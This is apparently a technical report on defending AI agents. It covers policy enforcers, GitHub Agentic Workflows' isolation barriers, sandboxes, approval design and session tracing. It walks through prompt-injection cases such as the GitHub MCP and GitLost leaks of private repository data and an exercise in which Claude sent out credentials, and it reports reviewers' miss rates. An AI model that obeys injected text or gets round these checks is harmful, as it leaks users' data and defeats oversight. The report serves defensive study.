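Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. Attack success fell this much even though the researchers automatically accepted every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, probably in part because the researchers had already allowed common read-only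 tools.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. A registry provides that information. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero.

Tool descriptions can also compromise the first policy. The model that writes it reads the list of available tools, and Shi and colleagues assume that everything the model receives at this stage is trustworthy. A poisoned description from an unreviewed MCP server could therefore influence the first policy, when the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. A person can review the first policy, but a company would do better to keep unreviewed descriptions away from the policy model.

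*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on error-prone handwritten policies and for leaving text output unprotected. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation. They also accept that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that makes an agent recommend the attacker's product.

### Mandatory access control for agents

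Under mandatory access control, an operating system enforces central rules that individual programs cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a system called SEAgent. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output is trusted or private. It then records how information flows between tools, agents and databases.

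Progent's example rule concerns the inputs to a single call, whereas SEAgent's main rules concern the path that led to it. One of them, in plain words, is:

*If an external tool has returned unfiltered content and that content could have reached the agent, block any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.*

The path can include several agents. In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, an untrusted browsing agent sends a trusted smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The smart-lock agent normally has permission to do this, but a similar rule for untrusted agents blocks the request.

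SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero, and no attacks succeeded on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-use tasks, it raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools and two in tasks with three or more, a rate of 5.13%. Both occurred when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would give attackers a way in.

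It is less clear how useful the protected agent remains. In the main comparison, its accuracy on API-Bank was close to that of an unprotected agent. But when the researchers turned on SEAgent's memory system, which carries information between requests, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% without protection. In a separate test with several agents, policy checks added less than six milliseconds on average. However, the researchers had not labelled the tools or enforced any policies, so the test could not measure how often the rules would block legitimate work.

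The rule quoted above also closely resembles the integrity rule in FIDES. When Costa and colleagues relied on labels and policy checks alone, agents completed far fewer AgentDojo tasks. Ji and colleagues measured their zero attack rate on AgentDojo and their low false-alarm rate on API-Bank, so a company should not expect both results until it has tested the rules on its own tasks.

When no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it and Progent blocks it. Progent's default is safer when a server adds an unfamiliar tool, but it interrupts more work when the policy is incomplete. SEAgent also relies on tools coming from a trusted developer, which an open MCP server does not guarantee. Neither system can verify what a server does with a call once the server accepts it. For example, a rule can limit a Slack message's recipient to Alice, but a stranger who runs the Slack server can still read the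 message and send it to someone else.

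## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the boundary around a project

Progent and SEAgent check what an agent does with its tools, while a project boundary limits which files, credentials and data the agent can reach. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running AI agents on code repositories, is a useful case because GitHub has explained the reasons for its barriers and researchers have since got private data past them.

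Maintainers use GitHub Agentic Workflows for jobs such as sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation. They describe the job in plain English in a text file, and list permissions and permitted outputs at the top. GitHub's compiler turns the file into a workflow for GitHub Actions, the service that ran Cline's issue agent. The agent can be Copilot, Claude, Codex or Antigravity. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub released the product to all plans on 28 October 2026, after previews in February and June.

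Ordinary GitHub Actions jobs put everything in one trust domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent in such a job could read login secrets, interfere with tool servers and contact any address on the internet. That access is convenient for a fixed script but dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' text. GitHub therefore designed Agentic Workflows assuming that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

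### A run that starts with an outsider's issue

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in a public repository, where a workflow labels new issues and replies to them.

1. A first job checks who started the run. By default, this must be someone with at least write access, so the stranger's issue goes no further. A maintainer can open the workflow to everyone, which GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* describes as high risk in a public repository. Suppose the maintainer has done this.
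2. The next job cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions that would notify people, neutralises HTML tags, removes control characters, shortens very long text and replaces links to unapproved sites.
3. The agent starts with permission to read the repository but not to change it. When it fetches other issues or comments, a gateway removes those that do not meet the workflow's trust level.
4. The agent chooses a label and writes a reply. It cannot post either one, so it saves both as requests.
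5. Once the agent has finished, software removes any credentials from the output. A second model then looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and can stop the run.
6. A separate job with write permission carries out the requests, but only those of a kind that the maintainer declared in advance.

The last step gives the strongest protection. The maintainer in this example has declared only labels and comments, so a code change would be blocked even if an agent were fooled into requesting one. The maintainer can also cap the number of outputs, for example at three pull requests per run, to stop an agent from flooding the project. According to GitHub, separating reading from writing adds one extra job to each run, which is little overhead for an enforced control.

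The cleaning and the second model are weaker. Cleaning blocks some formatting and link tricks, but a request in plain English passes through unchanged. The second model is a probabilistic defence, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so an injection that works on the agent may well work on the second model too.

The trust filter in the third step depends on who wrote the content and whether a maintainer has accepted it. In public repositories, the default setting admits content from owners, members and collaborators, along with anything already merged into the main code. A stranger with no history in the project gets the lowest trust level that a workflow can admit. Before the agent can sort strangers' bug reports, the maintainer must either lower the filter to that level or endorse each report with a label or an emoji reaction. Endorsing each report is safer, but it brings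 back some of the work the agent was meant to save.

### The barriers around the agent

The agent runs in a container, which separates its programs and network connections from the rest of the machine. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes several barriers around that container.

| Barrier | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Network allow-list: a proxy lets the agent contact only listed domains | Sending data straight to an attacker's server | Data can leave through a listed domain |
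| Model proxy: a separate container holds the key to the AI model and forwards the agent's requests | Theft of the key | Other code in the agent's container may use the model through the proxy |
| Tool containers: MCP servers run in their own containers, and a gateway holds their credentials | A compromised server reading the memory of other components | The server can return misleading text |
| Secret redaction: software removes credentials from the output | Publishing a password or access token | Confidential text that is not a credential can get through |

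Each domain on the network list includes all its subdomains, so a maintainer who allows a large hosting service may be allowing thousands of sites run by other people.

Keeping credentials away from the agent, as Kasselman and colleagues also require, is more reliable than redacting them afterwards. But a coding agent needs compilers and other programs, and many fail in a bare container. GitHub therefore lets the agent use software installed on the host machine, mostly through read-only folders, and hides selected locations behind empty ones. GitHub acknowledges that this involves a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness.

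The barriers also depend on the software that enforces them, so a flaw in the container system or the operating system's kernel could let an agent out. GitHub offers stronger isolation in small virtual machines as a preview feature. A default spending cap of $10 per run limits how long a diverted agent can keep working, but copying one confidential file costs very little.

Maintainers can also configure a workflow in ways that bypass the protections. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a maintainer adds a job that runs the agent's output as a command, the separate write step no longer protects the repository. Such additions need their own security review.

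### How private data reached a public repository

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, the company that demonstrated the poisoned tool descriptions, used GitHub's MCP server to show what can happen without a project boundary. According to the security site BeyondMachines, a user's agent could reach both public and private repositories, and an outsider had left malicious instructions in a public issue. When the user asked the agent to look at the public project's issues, it also read private repositories and made some of their contents public.

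The agent was a confused deputy, misusing its own valid access on an attacker's behalf, so GitHub's ordinary permission checks did not help. It did not need access to the private repositories to look through the public issues. A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak even if the model had followed every injected instruction. Invariant Labs' proposed rule limiting an agent to one repository per session would also have worked.

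In August, GitHub (2025) made its hosted MCP server block tool calls that would expose a detected secret in a public repository, although users can generally override the block. This helps protect passwords and access keys, but not sensitive information that doesn't look like a credential, such as a salary or an unreleased product plan. In December, GitHub added a "lockdown mode" and content filtering to protect agents from untrusted text.

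A similar leak affected Agentic Workflows during its public preview. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a test by Noma Security, which named the problem GitLost. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and it could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and reply with a public comment. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent posted the contents of a private file in its reply.

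Most of the barriers had nothing to block in this case. The agent did not need to contact an outside server or steal a key, and the maintainer had declared comments as a permitted output. The role check would probably not have helped either, because strangers can't normally assign issues, so an insider would have started the run. The remaining checks depended on a model's judgement. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the researchers got past GitHub's guardrails by trying variations of their request.

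An attacker needed no credentials or coding skill, as Noma stressed, but the organisation must first have given the workflow unusually broad access. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that by default the agent's GitHub tools can read the current repository and public ones, while other private repositories need extra authorisation. SecurityWeek's headline makes the danger sound more general than it is, because most workflows that keep the default access could not leak another private repository in this way.

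But the extra authorisation is easy to make too broad. Unless the maintainer lists repositories, the agent's tools can read every repository that the token covers. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it. A warning would be useful, but a safer default would limit the agent to the current repository until the maintainer named others.

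The confidentiality rule in FIDES would also have blocked the comment, because the public was not permitted to read the private file. GitHub's system already labels and tracks data from private repositories but does not yet use those labels to block leaks, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. The trust filter alone cannot stop data from moving between repositories. Rojas reports that the October release added enclaves intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

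A private repository is a good security boundary if the agent's token doesn't cover it, but not if the only protection is an instruction telling the model not to reveal its contents. One technology executive overstated the lesson of GitLost by concluding that "the private repo was never a security boundary".

### Keeping projects separate

A boundary around a project has to cover more than its repository. Suppose an accounting firm uses one agent for two clients. If the agent handles both in the same session, the first client's figures are still in its prompt when it writes to the second. Starting a new session for each client removes the figures from the prompt, but not from saved notes or shared folders, so the firm also needs to separate the agent's memory and files.

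Separate credentials are the most important part, because they limit the damage when one of the other separations fails. If an old note sends the agent looking for the first client's records, a token for the second client's account won't open them. The extra work is mainly administrative, since somebody has to create the accounts and keep each token's access up to date.

Projects can also change how an agent works, because a coding agent may load instructions, tool connections and commands from files in the project's folder. This is convenient when a team wrote the files, but a developer may open a project downloaded from a stranger. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code therefore ask whether the user trusts a new folder before loading its settings. The user can then inspect the files first, though many people will click yes without looking.

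Automated workflows have no user to ask whether a project's configuration should be trusted. *GitInject* (2026), a study of coding agents in automated build systems, describes how a stranger's pull request can add a configuration file that the agent then loads as trusted project guidance. The study found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action as of September 2026. Such agents have become common, though many of these workflows may be configured safely. GitHub Agentic Workflows reduces the risk by ignoring pull requests from forks, the separate copies where outsiders usually prepare changes, unless a maintainer allows them. A workflow can also load its settings only from the main branch, so that a proposed change cannot alter the agent reviewing it.

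### Sandboxes on a developer's computer

A GitHub workflow normally runs on a temporary machine that holds little besides the project. A developer's laptop may hold every project the developer has worked on, along with personal files and saved logins. Coding agents for laptops therefore use sandboxes, in which the operating system restricts which files and network connections the agent's commands can use.

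OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation from late 2025 describes similar designs. In its usual working mode, Codex lets commands change files in the project folder but blocks network access by default. Claude Code's optional sandbox also limits changes to the project folder, and it sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only approved domains. Codex's network default is stricter, but developers often need the network to install packages. A list of approved domains lets them do so without removing the restriction entirely.

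Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without network limits, a fooled agent could send private files to an attacker. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files, and so regain network access. Both products' default settings at the time restricted writing much more than reading, so an agent working for one client could read another client's folder on the same laptop. To keep clients' data apart, developers should block reading as well, or use a separate user account or virtual machine for each client.

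Unlike GitHub's workflows, the local sandboxes let the agent edit project files directly, and the developer reviews the result afterwards. This is faster for interactive programming and usually safe enough, because the developer can undo a bad edit. It would work poorly for public comments or releases, which people may read or install before anyone can withdraw them.

Both companies have had to fix flaws in these boundaries. In 2025, OpenAI fixed a bug that could make Codex treat a folder chosen by the model as writable. The block on network access still worked, which is a good reason to limit both file changes and network access. Anthropic fixed a bug that could let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had accepted the trust prompt. A sandbox is still much better than relying on the model to avoid harmful actions, but a company should keep it updated and avoid storing valuable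 credentials on the same machine.

### Work that spans several projects

Strict separation does not suit every job. A change to a shared library may require matching changes in ten other repositories, and an agent that can see only one repository may break the others. In its announcement of the public preview, GitHub (2026) quotes an executive at the car retailer Carvana who values the product partly for changes that span repositories. The GitHub Copilot app now groups repositories, chat threads and design files into one project because work often does not fit in one repository (GitHub, 2026).

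Companies therefore need a way to make exceptions without giving every agent access to every repository. They can list the repositories a task needs and issue a credential that covers only those. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps over personal access tokens for this, because the Apps have more precise permissions and their tokens are replaced automatically. The credential can let an agent read several repositories without letting it write to all of them.

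Exceptions are safest when all the repositories have the same readers. If an agent works across ten private repositories open to the same team, moving text between them reveals little. A workflow that reads private code and answers strangers in public is much riskier, because its replies can leak private data. It is better to split this job between two agents. One can read the public issue and write a short technical question, and the other can investigate the private code and report to an employee, who then writes the public reply. This takes longer but keeps the agent with private access from publishing anything.

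## Approvals: when a person must decide

An employee who reads an agent's findings before writing the public reply acts as an approver. Approval lets a person stop a consequential action that no rule covers, such as a payment. But every approval request interrupts someone, and people who get too many may stop reading them.

Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy as the share of consequential actions it can carry out without human approval while preserving security.

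### Counting approvals

They report human-in-the-loop load, which is the total number of times a person has to intervene across the tasks the agent completes. They also report TCR@*k*, the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, and its harness asks for approval only when an action fails a policy check.

| Task | Consequential actions | Actions that fail the check | Completed? |
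|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message that the user dictated | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Pay two invoices, one to an account number from an outside email | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Work through a ten-item list in an outside email | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Rebook a trip | 3 | 2 | No |

The load is 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. The agent completes one task in four without help, so TCR@0 is 25%. TCR@1 is 50%, and with unlimited approvals the agent completes 75% of tasks. Only two of the 13 consequential actions (15%) in the completed tasks went ahead without a person.

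If the user instead endorses the email containing the list by confirming once that it is genuine, the load falls to 2 and TCR@1 rises to 75%. Twelve of the 13 actions then go ahead without separate approval.

Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks from the load because a user would probably stop an agent that kept asking and made no progress. An agent can therefore have a low load partly because it completes fewer tasks, so the load means little without the completion rate.

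### Prudentia's results

The planner in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, can decide whether to request an endorsement. In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. Neither task required a consequential action after reading the text, so the planner opened the text without endorsement and finished without interrupting anyone. The planner cannot waive an approval, because software outside the model checks each call.

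The researchers did not let users declare private data shareable in the same way. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation, so they preferred a separate approval for each message.

The table shows the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Load | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
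| Labels and policy checks only | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asked, and it completed more tasks. But the benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without help, while FIDES completed 50.3%. Prudentia also cost roughly twice as much, about four to six US cents per task, but that is still much cheaper than interrupting an employee.

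On WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, the agent that always asked needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and website. Prudentia needed none, but the tasks suited it because an agent can upvote a post or add a given comment without reading anything a stranger wrote. Zero approvals would be unrealistic for an agent that answers customers' emails.

Both measures also count an action that passes the policy check as needing no human approval. This is reasonable for prompt injection, but a company that also wants people to catch requests the agent has misread will need more approvals than the measured load.

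### What an approval should contain

Suppose Dana's invoice agent displays the approval request "Pay the Northwind invoice?" Dana approves it, but the call contains a bank account number from a fraudulent email. The request summarized the task accurately but omitted the account number. The approval screen should therefore take its values from the call the harness is about to run, never from the model's description of it.

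| Part of the approval | Value in the call | A change that should void it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Make one payment | Set up a monthly payment |
| Recipient | Northwind | Any other supplier |
| Amount | €1,200 | €1,250 |
| Destination | Account ending 4417 | Any other account, even in Northwind's name |
| Number of uses | One | A second payment |

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the screen also show where data came from. A note that the account number came from an outside email would probably help Dana more than any other line on the screen.

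Even when a person approves the right values, the agent may be able to change them afterwards. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The system recomputes these when the agent submits the call and rejects any mismatch. In 282 test workflows, a control that checked only the original authorisation let changed arguments through every time. Also checking the exact values stopped all of them.

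The comparison must treat "€1,200" and "1200.00 EUR" as the same amount, but two account numbers that differ by one digit as different destinations. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool to handle this. The share of equivalent calls that the system failed to match fell from 13.9% to 0.9%, and it never matched two calls with different effects. Somebody has to write those rules, and many companies will not have them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default.

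The system also needs accurate labels showing which tools can make changes. When Xu and colleagues wrongly marked such tools as read-only, 97% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

Old permissions can cause similar problems. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, a support agent keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can then reach account functions that should require a new check for each request.

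### One approval, several payments

An agent can pay the same bill twice even when the approval is tied to exact values. Shah and Kathrotia warn in their November 2026 paper that one approval can lead to several executions when an agent retries, delegates or resumes after a crash. They take this finding from an August paper by Xu and colleagues, which gives the example of a $500 transfer.

1. The user confirms the transfer, and the issuer, the service that turns approvals into credentials, creates a single-use token.
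2. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement never reaches the agent.
3. The agent assumes that the transfer may have failed and requests it again.
4. The issuer has recorded only that the first token is spent, so it creates a new one for the same approval.
5. The second token pays another $500.

The agent used each token only once, so a rule against reusing tokens does not help. No attacker is necessary either.

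Xu and colleagues tested how often agents ask again by running three families of models through 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. Across 10,152 runs, the agents made an equivalent second request 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after delegation or a restart. An issuer that tracked only tokens granted all of these second requests, though they were not completed double payments.

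To fix this, the issuer keeps a permanent record of each approval and counts its executions. A repeated request then returns the existing record, whatever token the agent holds. If the user wants to pay the same amount twice, they confirm twice and the issuer creates two records. Shah and Kathrotia add that this count must be stored outside the prompt, because a retry or rollback can cut or replay the conversation.

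Even with counting at the issuer, a system that crashes after sending a payment can't determine whether the payment went through. Xu and colleagues therefore attach the same identifier to every retry, and the receiving service must ignore any request whose identifier it has already processed. When the service did this, their system produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software, but duplicates still occurred when it did not. The extra steps took less than a millisecond on average. A simpler design that kept the same records on a server worked equally well, so companies do not need a new kind of token.

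Newer models may make fewer repeated requests. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 test episodes in Claude Code with no duplicate or unauthorised effects, but the researchers had clarified the task instructions. Zero in 288 is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which is high enough to justify keeping the count for payments.

### How often people accept prompts

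The best public figures on approvals come from coding agents, because their users see so many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% and concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. If 99% of requests are harmless, a careful reviewer should accept about 99% of them. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Anthropic's research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

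The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it sells. But neither point easily explains the decline over a session, which is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

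Sandboxes remove many of these approval prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of every 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval.

### Automated reviewers

OpenAI now has a second AI agent review those 720 actions. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would interrupt the user about 200 times as often.

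Claude Code has a similar reviewer. As of 12 November, it was on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and text injected into a web page never reaches it directly. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

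The companies' own tests show how often these reviewers miss harmful actions.

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
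| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to rank the products, and outside tests can give quite different results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run injection attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but the models also resisted almost all of the attacks without it.

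Ambiguous requests are harder to review. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 ambiguous permission scenarios in which Claude Code's reviewer missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the reviewer. The scenarios were unusually difficult, so 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the reviewer when the user's instructions are vague.

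Anthropic's analysis of its own reviewer's mistakes supports the same conclusion. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not consented to overwriting the project's history. Approvals tied to exact values avoid this mistake because they do not cover a different action.

Approval by a person or a reviewer helps little when the attacker has fooled the person. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check of the user's intent had no grounds to block it. Limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

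### Matching the control to the risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say a person should approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions qualify. Their examples include system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Kolluri and colleagues reply that frequent requests teach people to approve without thinking, and that enforced policies are a better defence against attacks because fatigue does not affect them.

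Both sides are right, but about different kinds of action. The agencies are mainly concerned with rare, damaging actions, while the evidence of fatigue comes from routine commands. Kolluri and colleagues accept that policies cannot replace people as a check on model errors, and Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

They would disagree more about outgoing network traffic. A coding agent uses the network constantly, and Trębacz and colleagues describe many of the requests that leave Codex's sandbox as mundane. Asking a person to approve each one would soon cause the fatigue that makes approvals useless. A list of permitted sites can let routine traffic through, so that a person reviews only unfamiliar destinations. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation similarly recommends changing the sandbox's limits first if too many ordinary actions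 need review.

The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents running on the same model may miss the same problems, so an enforced rule is preferable wherever somebody can write one. A company might divide the work as follows.

| Action | What decides |
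|---|---|
| Edit files inside a sandboxed project | The sandbox, with no prompt |
| Download a package from an unfamiliar site | An automated reviewer, then a person if it refuses |
| Pay an approved invoice to a known account | An enforced rule on the exact values, with a count of uses |
| Pay a new account, release software or delete records | A person, who sees the exact call |

People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety.

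Whether a call needs approval must depend on the values in the call as well as the tool's name, because the same payment tool can send €20 to a regular supplier or €20,000 to a new account. It must also depend on earlier calls. If payments under €2,000 need no approval, an agent could make ten payments of €1,900 without anyone reviewing them, so the rule should limit the daily total too.

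## Session traces: reconstructing what an agent did

A session trace is a linked record of one agent run, from the first request to the last effect. Each step covers one event, such as a tool call or an approval, and carries identifiers that connect it to the other steps. Investigators need this kind of record, kept by software outside the agent, when a payment goes wrong. Enforcing a daily payment limit also requires such software to keep a record of earlier payments.

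### A minimum record

OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the work, the agent and its task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals, and the result and its effect. Suppose Dana asks an invoice agent to pay invoice 118, and the company requires approval for every payment. Each line of the trace below also includes identifiers for Dana, the invoice agent and task 318.

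| Line | Input and its source | Tool call and destination | Policy decision | Approval | Result and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's request | None | Task allowed | Not needed | Task opened |
| 2 | Invoice number, from line 1 | Read invoice 118 on the mail server | Allowed | Not needed | Untrusted text returned, nothing changed |
| 3 | Supplier's name, from line 2 | Look up Northwind in the supplier register | Allowed | Not needed | Account ending 4417 returned, nothing changed |
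| 4 | Order number, from line 2 | Look up the order in the purchasing system | Allowed | Not needed | Order for €1,200 returned, nothing changed |
| 5 | Account from line 3, amount from line 4 | Pay €1,200 through the payment system | Held for approval | Dana, first use | Payment 9031 made |
| 6 | Payment number, from line 5 | Update invoice 118 in the ledger | Allowed | Not needed | Invoice marked as paid |

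Nothing went wrong in this run. But if Northwind says three weeks later that the money never arrived, an investigator can find the answers to most of their first questions in line 5.

| Field | Question | Answer in line 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting person | Who was the agent working for? | Dana |
| Agent and task | Which agent acted, and on what job? | The invoice agent, on task 318 |
| Input and its source | Where did the details come from? | The supplier register and the purchase order |
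| Policy decision | Which rule applied? | Payments need approval |
| Tool call and destination | What did the agent request, and from which system? | €1,200 to account 4417, from the payment system |
| Approval | Who agreed, and how often has the approval been used? | Dana, once |
| Result and effect | What changed? | Payment 9031 left the company's account |

The source of the account number matters most here. If the number came from the emailed invoice, the investigator would suspect fraud. The trace needs both the result a tool returns and the effect of its action, because a tool can return an error after the action has gone through. The payment system's record is better evidence of the effect than a message from the agent.

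One log rarely contains all of this. OpenAI suggests combining records from the access gateway, the computer the agent ran on, and the harness. The gateway records show what the agent attempted and under what authority. The harness records can help explain the purpose of an action and which credentials the agent used. A shared task number makes the records much easier to match.

### How OpenTelemetry represents a run

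OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for software logs, measurements and traces. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation, its start and end times, and the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for agent operations. Dana's run would be an `invoke_agent` span containing a `chat` span for each model call and five `execute_tool` spans for lines 2 to 6. Standard fields identify the agent, its version, the model and the conversation.

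With shared names, a company can change its monitoring product without rewriting all of its agents' logging. A related set of conventions for MCP carries the trace's identifier to the tool server so the server's records can join the same trace. This works only if the server's software supports it.

The conventions leave out some of the fields in Dana's trace. Shah and Kathrotia note that the conventions have no labels for how far to trust an input and no count of how often an approval has been used. A company can add its own fields, but other firms' products won't be able to interpret them. Adding a task number to every record should become easier. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.58.0 of the general specification added a way to attach a detail to everything recorded within a scope, though the software libraries still had to adopt it.

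The agent conventions still have the official status "Development". In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository so that their maintainers could revise them without waiting for the main release cycle. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only directs readers there. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry.

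Field names may therefore still change. The project also asks existing tools to keep producing the older names by default, so two tools in one company may describe the same event differently. Companies can use the format now, but they should pin the version and check that their searches and alerts still work after each upgrade.

### Recording what passes between steps

A record of tool calls can miss failures that happen between calls. Shah and Kathrotia identify eight ways the harness transfers information between the prompt, the session's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world, and specify what it should record at each transfer. These records can also support controls while the agent is running.

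| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record | Control it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool result enters the prompt | It contains an injected instruction | Source, labels and the call that produced it | Label checks, as in FIDES |
| The harness loads rule files, tool definitions and memories | A written security rule has no control behind it | Hashes of the files and the control that enforces each rule | Enforced rules and limits on which memories to load |
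| The harness condenses old conversation | A user's restriction disappears | Restrictions and identifiers before and after | Restrictions stored separately from the summary |
| The agent saves a memory | Unchecked text persists into later sessions | Source, writer and any test result | Refusal of memories from untrusted sources |
| The harness merges memories | A claim loses its source or goes out of date | Original entries, their authority and what replaced them | Limits on what a memory can authorise |
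| The agent acts | The action is unauthorised | Tool, inputs, approval and number of uses | Least privilege and counted approvals |
| The harness undoes earlier work | Some of the discarded state survives | Identifiers for the restored files, conversation, memory and model session | A complete restore or a fresh session |
| One agent delegates to another | Bad data or excess authority passes on | Task, inputs, permissions and returned result | Narrower permissions for each sub-agent |

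Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which several of these failures are common. Methods for condensing a conversation kept an average of only 17% of users' restrictions, although most restrictions survived when software extracted and stored them separately. When systems merged memories, claims lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

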